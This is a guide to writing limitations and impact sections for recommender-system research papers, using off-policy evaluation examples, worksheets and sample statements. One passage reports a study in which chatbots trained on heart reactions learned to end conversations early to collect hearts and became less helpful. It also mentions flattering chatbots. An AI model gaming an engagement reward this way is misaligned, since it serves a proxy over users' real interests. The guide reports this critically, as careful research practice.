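$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,i)} \frac{\pi(i \mid u)}{b_{ui}}\, r_{ui}$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, and $r_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ clicked on item $i$ and 0 if not. The old system showed the item to that user with probability $b_{ui}$, and the new one would show it with probability $\pi(i \mid u)$. A record gets more weight if the new system would show the item more often than the old one did.

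Suppose video A has a click rate of 10 percent and video B 20 percent. The old system showed A 90 percent of the time, while the new one would show B 80 percent of the time.

| Video | Showings in the log | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 160 |

The weighted total is 180 clicks in 1,000 showings, or 18 percent, which is the new system's true click rate. Without weighting, the estimate from the log would have been 11 percent.

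The method fails if the old system never showed B. The log then contains 1,000 showings of A and about 100 clicks, each with a weight of 0.2, so the estimate is 2 percent. The true rate is still 18 percent, but the log has no records of B to reweight. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that the estimate falls short, on average, by the reward the new system would have received from items the old one never showed. Here that is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percentage points.

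The estimate is also unreliable when the old system rarely showed an item. If B had appeared once in 1,000 showings, its weight would be 800, and a single click on it would push the estimate above 80 percent.

A service can prevent the gap by giving every item at least a small chance of appearing, as *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) notes. This exploration also makes the log more useful for testing later systems. But the larger the catalogue, the less often exploration shows each item. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) considers a service with about a million items, 1,000 equally common situations and a billion records, 1 percent of them from exploration. That leaves 10,000 exploratory showings per situation, so in each situation exploration never shows about 99 percent of the items.

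Other services do not explore and always show the items with the highest scores, so each item's probability of being shown is either 0 or 1. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes using the randomness in people's clicks instead, which loosens the requirement on what the old system must have shown. The example paper could use the standard formula only if the app's public log included the probability of each showing.

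Even a perfect estimate of this kind covers only the situations in the log, which were recorded before the new system had changed anyone's behaviour or retrained on the results. To evaluate a sequence of recommendations, researchers have to multiply the weights for each step. If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations in a row, the weight for that sequence is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, so a handful of records can determine the result.

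Field experiments need no such weights. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), an industry perspective, calls them the gold standard but notes that companies can run only a few at once and that results may not hold when conditions change. The treatment and control groups also often share a model, and when it trains on everyone's behaviour, the treatment group's responses can alter the control group's recommendations. Luo and colleagues think this would have made their own estimates too low.

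To measure the whole loop, a company would have to train a separate model for each group, using only that group's data, and retrain each model several times. The groups should be the same size, because a model with more data might perform better for that reason alone.

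## Writing the limitations and impact sections

A sentence such as "our system may affect users" is too vague for a reviewer to check. For each possible effect, authors should explain how their method could cause it, who would bear it, what they did and did not measure, and what a service should test or change before using the method. The answers fit into a few short paragraphs.

### Finding the limitations

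Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, present a set of exercises for finding the limitations of a study, which they developed with 30 researchers. Authors start by listing constraints they could not avoid (such as too little time or data), problems they did not expect, and decisions they made. They then compare their notes with seven types of limitation:

- fidelity, or how well the study matches the real problem behind it
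- generalizability to other settings
- robustness to small changes in the assumptions
- reproducibility
- resource requirements
- value tensions, such as giving up privacy for accuracy
- vulnerability to mistakes and misuse

When Smith and colleagues showed participants a list of limitation types first, the participants thought of little beyond the examples. Before seeing the list, many participants had defined limitations as a lack of generalizability or robustness. In preference learning, the most damaging limitation is often poor fidelity, because the recorded behaviour may not match what people want.

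Authors fill in a worksheet row for each limitation, listing the limitation's type, its source, what they could have done instead, and what different readers need to know. In one example, researchers hire workers to label social media comments as toxic. They could have asked the platform's own users instead. Because they didn't, their claims apply only to what the workers consider toxic. A chatbot paper that relies on hired raters could limit its claims in the same way.

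The most important row for the example paper covers the decision to treat the longer-watched video as the preferred one, which is a limitation of fidelity. Surveying users instead was possible but would have cost more. Researchers need to know that the model predicts watch time, and companies need to know that its accuracy does not measure satisfaction.

The first two exercises take about 45 minutes and the rest at least another hour. There is little evidence that they work. Four researchers tried a near-final version on their own unpublished papers, and all felt better prepared to write about limitations, but they were from the designers' institutions or were close collaborators. Nobody tested whether their limitations sections improved. Several researchers interviewed earlier said they would have changed their study if they had used such a tool sooner, which is a good reason to fill in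 the worksheet while planning the experiments.

### Finding harms that authors overlook

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examines the impact statements of 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2020. Some authors treated a benefit to companies as a benefit to everyone. Others blamed any harm on ill-intentioned users or careless engineers, or weighed a harm against an unrelated benefit. In the better statements, authors considered several groups of people, admitted uncertainty, gave concrete examples and discussed the risks of their own remedies. The study does not count how often each habit occurred.

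Boyarskaya and colleagues argue that general checklists can narrow what authors imagine because they ignore differences between systems. They suggest that authors think about who could be affected, how people interact with the system, and when and how harm might occur. Those affected may not be users, such as people who make or appear in the videos on a video app. An app that automatically plays the next video gives viewers less control than one that waits for a tap. Some harms, such as a lost night's sleep, are immediate, while a change in taste may take months.

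These prompts will identify more possible harms than a paper has room to discuss. Authors should keep harms that could follow directly from their method and have some support in earlier research, along with any that would be severe even if rare. Boyarskaya and colleagues also recommend consulting the people who might be affected. For a paper on video ranking, researchers could simply ask a few regular viewers what they regret watching.

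### Deciding what goes where

Smith and colleagues also recommend discussing limitations and social effects in separate sections. Many effects need a sentence in both, one in the limitations section on what the study did not measure and one in the impact section on the possible harm.

Suppose the example paper includes the two checks described earlier, a survey of 400 volunteers and a comparison of more and less active users. The table sorts the paper's material.

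| Possible effect | How the model could cause it | Who would bear it | For the limitations section | For the impact statement: what a service should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading what people want | It treats longer viewing as preference | People who watch out of habit or curiosity | Watch time matched stated preference in 65 percent of pairs | Ask users about what they watched |
| Overuse | Correct predictions favour videos that are hard to stop watching | People trying to watch less, especially at night | Nobody has used the new ranking | Measure night use and satisfaction |
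| Preference shift | Repeated exposure creates new tastes | Regular users | No record of what people wanted before and after | Survey the same users over several months |
| Worse service for some | Active users supply most of the pairs | Light users | Accuracy fell for the less active half | Limit the pairs per user and test again |
| Feedback loop | The model retrains on videos it chose to show | Makers of overlooked videos, and viewers who would have liked them | The log was fixed | Show some videos at random and test after retraining |

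### What each kind of evidence supports

The next table shows how far each kind of evidence would let the authors go. The simulation and field-experiment results are invented.

| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | If exposure makes people like a topic more, the model can narrow their tastes | The model narrows people's tastes |
| Offline evaluation | The model predicts watch time better on this app's log | Users prefer the new ranking |
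| Simulation | When simulated users follow these rules, views concentrate on fewer videos | Views will concentrate on a real app |
| User survey | Volunteers preferred the longer-watched video in 65 percent of pairs | The new ranking satisfies people more |
| Field experiment | The new ranking raised night use by 2 percent on this app over six weeks | It would have the same effect elsewhere, or after a year |

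In a theoretical paper, adding "in our model" is often enough to keep a claim within what was shown. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and Amo Alonso, 2026) proves that opinions cluster more when recommendations influence them more. Its abstract ends by citing "the power of socially-aware recommender systems in combating opinion polarization" but mentions no test on people, so it would be safer to claim only that the system reduces polarisation in the paper's model.

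*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) uses written prompts to set the behaviour of simulated users. One prompt has them watch a few items outside their tastes, and another has them rely heavily on the recommender. Such a simulation can compare recommenders for users who follow those instructions, but it cannot show how many real people behave either way.

The results of a user study may be mixed. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) describes a news recommender that displayed the interests it had inferred and let people adjust them. Compared with a traditional interface, it helped people realise that they were in a filter bubble. Most users ended up with less extreme news, but some moved to greater extremes, and many of those who moved to the centre saw less political variety. The study supports the claim that the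 interface raised awareness, but the claim "Our interface reduces filter bubbles" would leave out the other results.

Field experiments support claims only about the outcomes researchers measure and the period over which they measure them. After the sleep-reminder campaign backfired, Luo and colleagues argued that platforms should judge such changes by their long-term effects on the whole system as well as their immediate results.

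Authors with no evidence of their own can cite other people's. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) summarises studies in which users wanted diversity or opposing viewpoints while recommenders prioritised past engagement. It could support the claim that watch time may not reflect what people want, but not an estimate of how often this happens on a particular app.

### Both sections for the example paper

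With the two checks done, the authors could write:

> **Limitations.** Our model predicts which of two videos a user will watch longer. We tested it only on one app's log of videos chosen by its existing recommender. We did not show the new rankings to anyone or retrain the model on its own results. When we asked 400 volunteers which of two videos they would rather the app had shown them, only 65 percent (±5 points) chose the one they had watched longer. Our gain in predicting watch time may therefore bring a much smaller gain in showing people what they want. Accuracy rose from 68 to 71 percent for all users, but fell by 1 point (±0.4), from 66 to 65 percent, for the less active half. We could not check results for teenagers because the log does not include ages. **Impact statement.** A video app could use this model to help people find videos they enjoy, though we have not measured enjoyment.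 Even correct predictions could harm people by favouring videos they find hard to stop watching, especially at night. Less active users might get worse recommendations. If the app retrained the model on its own results, it could gradually change users' tastes and hide videos that happened to do poorly at first. Before adopting the model, a service should compare it with its current ranking in a field experiment that includes several rounds of retraining. It should measure night-time use, ask people whether they are glad of what they watched, and report results for less active users separately. If viewing rises but satisfaction falls, it should not adopt the model. Limiting the number of training pairs per user might help less active users, but we have not tested this.

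A generic version of the same sections might read:

> **Limitations**
>
> We evaluated our model on one dataset. Testing it on other platforms is a promising direction for future work.
>
> **Impact statement**
>
> By predicting users' preferences more accurately, our model improves their experience. Like any recommender system, it could contribute to filter bubbles or bias if misused. We encourage practitioners to deploy it responsibly.

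The most important change is to replace "users' preferences" with "the video that a user will watch longer." The authors should make the same change in the title and abstract.

"One dataset" is true but uninformative. Readers of the specific version learn that an existing recommender chose the videos in the log, so they can work out why the results might not hold for a new ranking. That version also gives the results of two checks instead of promising future work. A reviewer could ask to see the survey question or recalculate the figures for light users.

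The authors present a better experience as a fact in the generic impact statement, but in the specific one they admit they have not measured enjoyment. They also drop "if misused", because a company could cause overuse by running the model exactly as intended. "Filter bubbles or bias" could apply to any recommender, so they name the people affected and describe how the harm would happen.

A test with a condition for abandoning the model replaces the advice to "deploy it responsibly." A company could ignore the test, but an outsider could tell whether it had. The paper also describes its remedy, limiting the pairs per user, as untested, because it could make the model less accurate for everyone else.

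The specific version makes the paper look less impressive, mainly because it reports, without apology, a loss for half the users. Smith and colleagues cite a guide for health researchers that describes three ways of writing about limitations: apologising for them, dismissing them as unimportant, or explaining what they mean for the results. Only the third helps readers decide how to use the work.

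If the authors could not run a survey, they could write that watch time may differ from preference, cite evidence, and say they do not know how often the two agree on this app. This is weaker than reporting a figure but much better than calling watch time "preference".

### Changes for a pure theory paper

In a theory paper, the limitations are mostly assumptions. One participant told Smith and colleagues that a limitation is whatever makes "your stuff" stop working when the assumptions are removed. Authors should therefore name the assumption least likely to hold and explain what would happen without it.

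*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies groups of users who deliberately give some items higher ratings. One of its results is that an engagement-based platform gains more from this than from truthful ratings. The proof relies on defining the platform's benefit as the total of all ratings, which inflated ratings naturally increase. A suitable statement for this result might read:

> We prove that if a platform's benefit equals the total of all ratings, the platform gains when a group of users overrates an item. The result may not hold if poor recommendations drive other users away. We have not tested it on people. An organised group could overrate items to promote overlooked music or misleading videos.

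The authors don't need to apologise for the lack of experiments. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a theory paper "shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments", though reviewers should still consider whether its assumptions are appropriate. The authors also don't need to recommend a field experiment for a method that no service could use yet.

### Changes for a deployed system

Once people have used a system, its developers should replace most of the "could" and "might" in these sections with results. They should report how many people took part and for how long, what happened to those most at risk, and what would make the company withdraw the system. They should also say who would make that decision and how users can complain. If they did not measure an effect on existing users, they should explain why.

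Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a test of this kind at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained chatbots to attract Love Reactions, heart emojis that users added to about one answer in 1,000. They built a reward model to predict these reactions and gave it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, reactions rose by 9.7 percent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent at 0.3.

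The paper openly reports many of the side effects, in enough detail for another company to check for them in its own system. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent at the higher weight, because people often add a heart at the end of a conversation and the chatbot learned to end conversations early. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model also sometimes marked down proper refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

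Some of the paper's claims are too broad. Its introduction reports a gain of up to 28 percent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that gain scored 16 percent lower on helpfulness and also lower on safety. Han and colleagues say early on that they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction, yet later call Love Reactions "a solid proxy" for it. Their main evidence is that new users who gave more of these reactions were more likely to be active in their second week, but people can return for reasons other than satisfaction.

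The smaller gain is also uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 19 percent, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Han and colleagues assigned users, not prompts, to the different versions, so a few people who give hearts often could make the true uncertainty larger. This belongs in a limitations section, but the main text has neither a limitations section nor an impact statement.

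That is a serious omission because reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The paper does not report whether those users felt less lonely, came to depend on the chatbot or made better decisions. As the experiments on flattering chatbots showed, a higher rating need not mean that an answer helped. The authors could have written a useful impact statement from their own results:

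> The largest gains came in conversations about relationships and companionship. We did not measure whether users in these conversations were better off. A service should not treat more heart reactions as proof of benefit, and before training on them it should test the effects on loneliness, dependence and the quality of advice.

### A specific answer in a paper on dislikes

In *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, Kim, Hwang and Park (2026) tested recommenders designed to learn from dislikes as well as likes. On four of five datasets, these did little better than chance at ranking an item the user liked above one they disliked. Standard measures had hidden the problem because they neither reward nor penalize a disliked item. The researchers propose measures that subtract a penalty, γ, for each disliked item.

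Suppose a user likes five items in the test data. One recommender's list contains three of them and nothing the user dislikes, while another's contains four of them and two disliked items. Ordinary recall, the share of liked items that the list includes, is 0.6 for the first list and 0.8 for the second. With the penalty, the second list scores

$$\frac{4 - 2\gamma}{5}$$

This gives 0.7 when γ is 0.25 and 0.4 when γ is 1, so the first list wins whenever γ is above 0.5.

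Kim and colleagues answer "Yes" on broader impacts in their NeurIPS checklist. They describe fewer disliked recommendations as the intended benefit, and warn that developers who rely too heavily on the new measures might produce over-cautious recommenders that stop people from exploring. Their remedy is to report results for several values of γ.

This is a good answer for its length. The harm comes from this method, and the two lists show why the remedy is useful, since a reader who saw only one value of γ might not realise that the ranking depends on it. "Intended" is also accurate, because the researchers used existing datasets and did not test the measures on users.

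The answer could be more specific about who would lose from over-cautious recommendations, such as people whose tastes are still changing and the makers of divisive videos. It could also mention that a recorded dislike may be misleading, because negative feedback can include skips, and someone may skip a song they love because they heard it an hour ago.

### Replying to reviewers

The best reply to a reviewer's request depends on what the paper claims and what data the authors already have. NeurIPS tells reviewers who suggest an experiment to explain what question it would answer. Authors can start from that question, since there may be an easier way to answer it. They have 10,000 characters to respond to each review.

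Suppose a reviewer of the example paper asks for results for less active users. If the paper doesn't already report them, the authors should add the analysis, because the data are in the log and the work would take an afternoon. Their reply should report the one-point drop, since saying only that overall accuracy improved would avoid the question. It should also include the sentence they will add to the paper.

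Another reviewer might ask for proof that people prefer the new ranking. This objection is fair if the paper claims to predict preferences, but the authors cannot run a proper field experiment in five days. They should narrow the claim instead:

> We agree that our tests do not show this. We will replace "preferences" with "watch time" in the title, abstract and conclusion, and state in the limitations section that nobody has used the new ranking.

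This change is safer to make before submission, because NeurIPS lets authors edit the title and abstract of an accepted paper only if they remain substantially the same.

A request to simulate the feedback loop is harder to settle. If the paper makes claims about long-term use, it needs some evidence for them, and a simulation with several rules for users' behaviour would help. If it claims only to predict watch time in a fixed log, a sentence saying that the feedback loop was not tested is enough. A hurried simulation with one convenient rule could falsely reassure readers.

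Authors can also disagree with reviewers. If a reviewer wants the example paper to warn that the model could create faked videos, the authors can reply that it only ranks existing ones, so that harm fails NeurIPS's test of a direct path from the work. But they should first consider whether the reviewer has noticed a related problem. The model might promote faked videos if they hold people's attention, and the paper should include a sentence about that.

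Replying is most uncomfortable when a reviewer uses the authors' own admission against them, perhaps by arguing that 65 percent agreement makes watch time useless. The authors should not withdraw the figure or play it down. They can point out that the comparison between models still holds for watch time, which many services use, and that readers can use the survey to judge how much that comparison is worth. But the reviewer is right if the paper's main claim is about satisfaction.

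When authors promise reviewers a change, they should include the exact wording. Some authors have dropped their concessions after a rejection, and a vague offer to "discuss this further" is easy to forget. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and replies for accepted papers, so readers can check whether a promised sentence appeared.

### Speculation, space and candour

Researchers disagree about whether to mention effects they have not tested. One expert told Smith and colleagues that authors should make their "I don't knows" very explicit. Another feared that speculative warnings could discourage useful research and last for decades without evidence, like some of the advice given to pregnant women.

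Authors can meet both concerns by stating what they know and then clearly labelling what they suspect. For example, "Our model favours videos that people watch for longer, and we have not tested whether this increases night-time use" gives a reason for concern without predicting the result, whereas "Our model will addict teenagers" is an unsupported prediction. Authors should usually leave out a harm if they cannot describe a plausible way their method could lead to it.

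Smith and colleagues suggest that authors who are short of space concentrate on the limitations that most affect the validity of the findings. In the example paper, the gap between watch time and preference should therefore come before the lack of data from other apps. Many venues allow the completed worksheet to go in an appendix. Authors can also save space by citing earlier work on remedies instead of describing each one. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* encourages such citations.

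More than half of the people Smith and colleagues interviewed raised a fear of rejection. One tried to disclose only a few limitations to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another left out limitations with possible effects on society because other papers did not mention such things.

No wording can remove the risk of a lower score. Authors can reduce it by finding the weakness early enough to run a small check, and by making claims that remain true after they admit it. The example paper would be hard to defend if it claimed to predict preferences and then disclosed the 65 percent figure, but the same figure is a useful extra result if the paper claims only to predict watch time.

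### When a short statement is enough

A sentence or two is enough when the work has no clear path to a particular use, or when it does not change what a system does to people. A proof about a general optimization method meets the first condition. Boyarskaya and colleagues consider it a concerning trend when theory papers suggest that their authors need not think about impact. Even these authors should therefore briefly explain why they have nothing to add, which ICML's stock sentence does not do.

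A method that trains an existing recommender in half the time, without changing its rankings, meets the second condition. Its authors could write:

> Our method produces the same rankings as the original system, so we expect the same effects on each user. Lower costs may lead more services to adopt it.

If the faster method changed the rankings even slightly, they would have to check who received the different recommendations.
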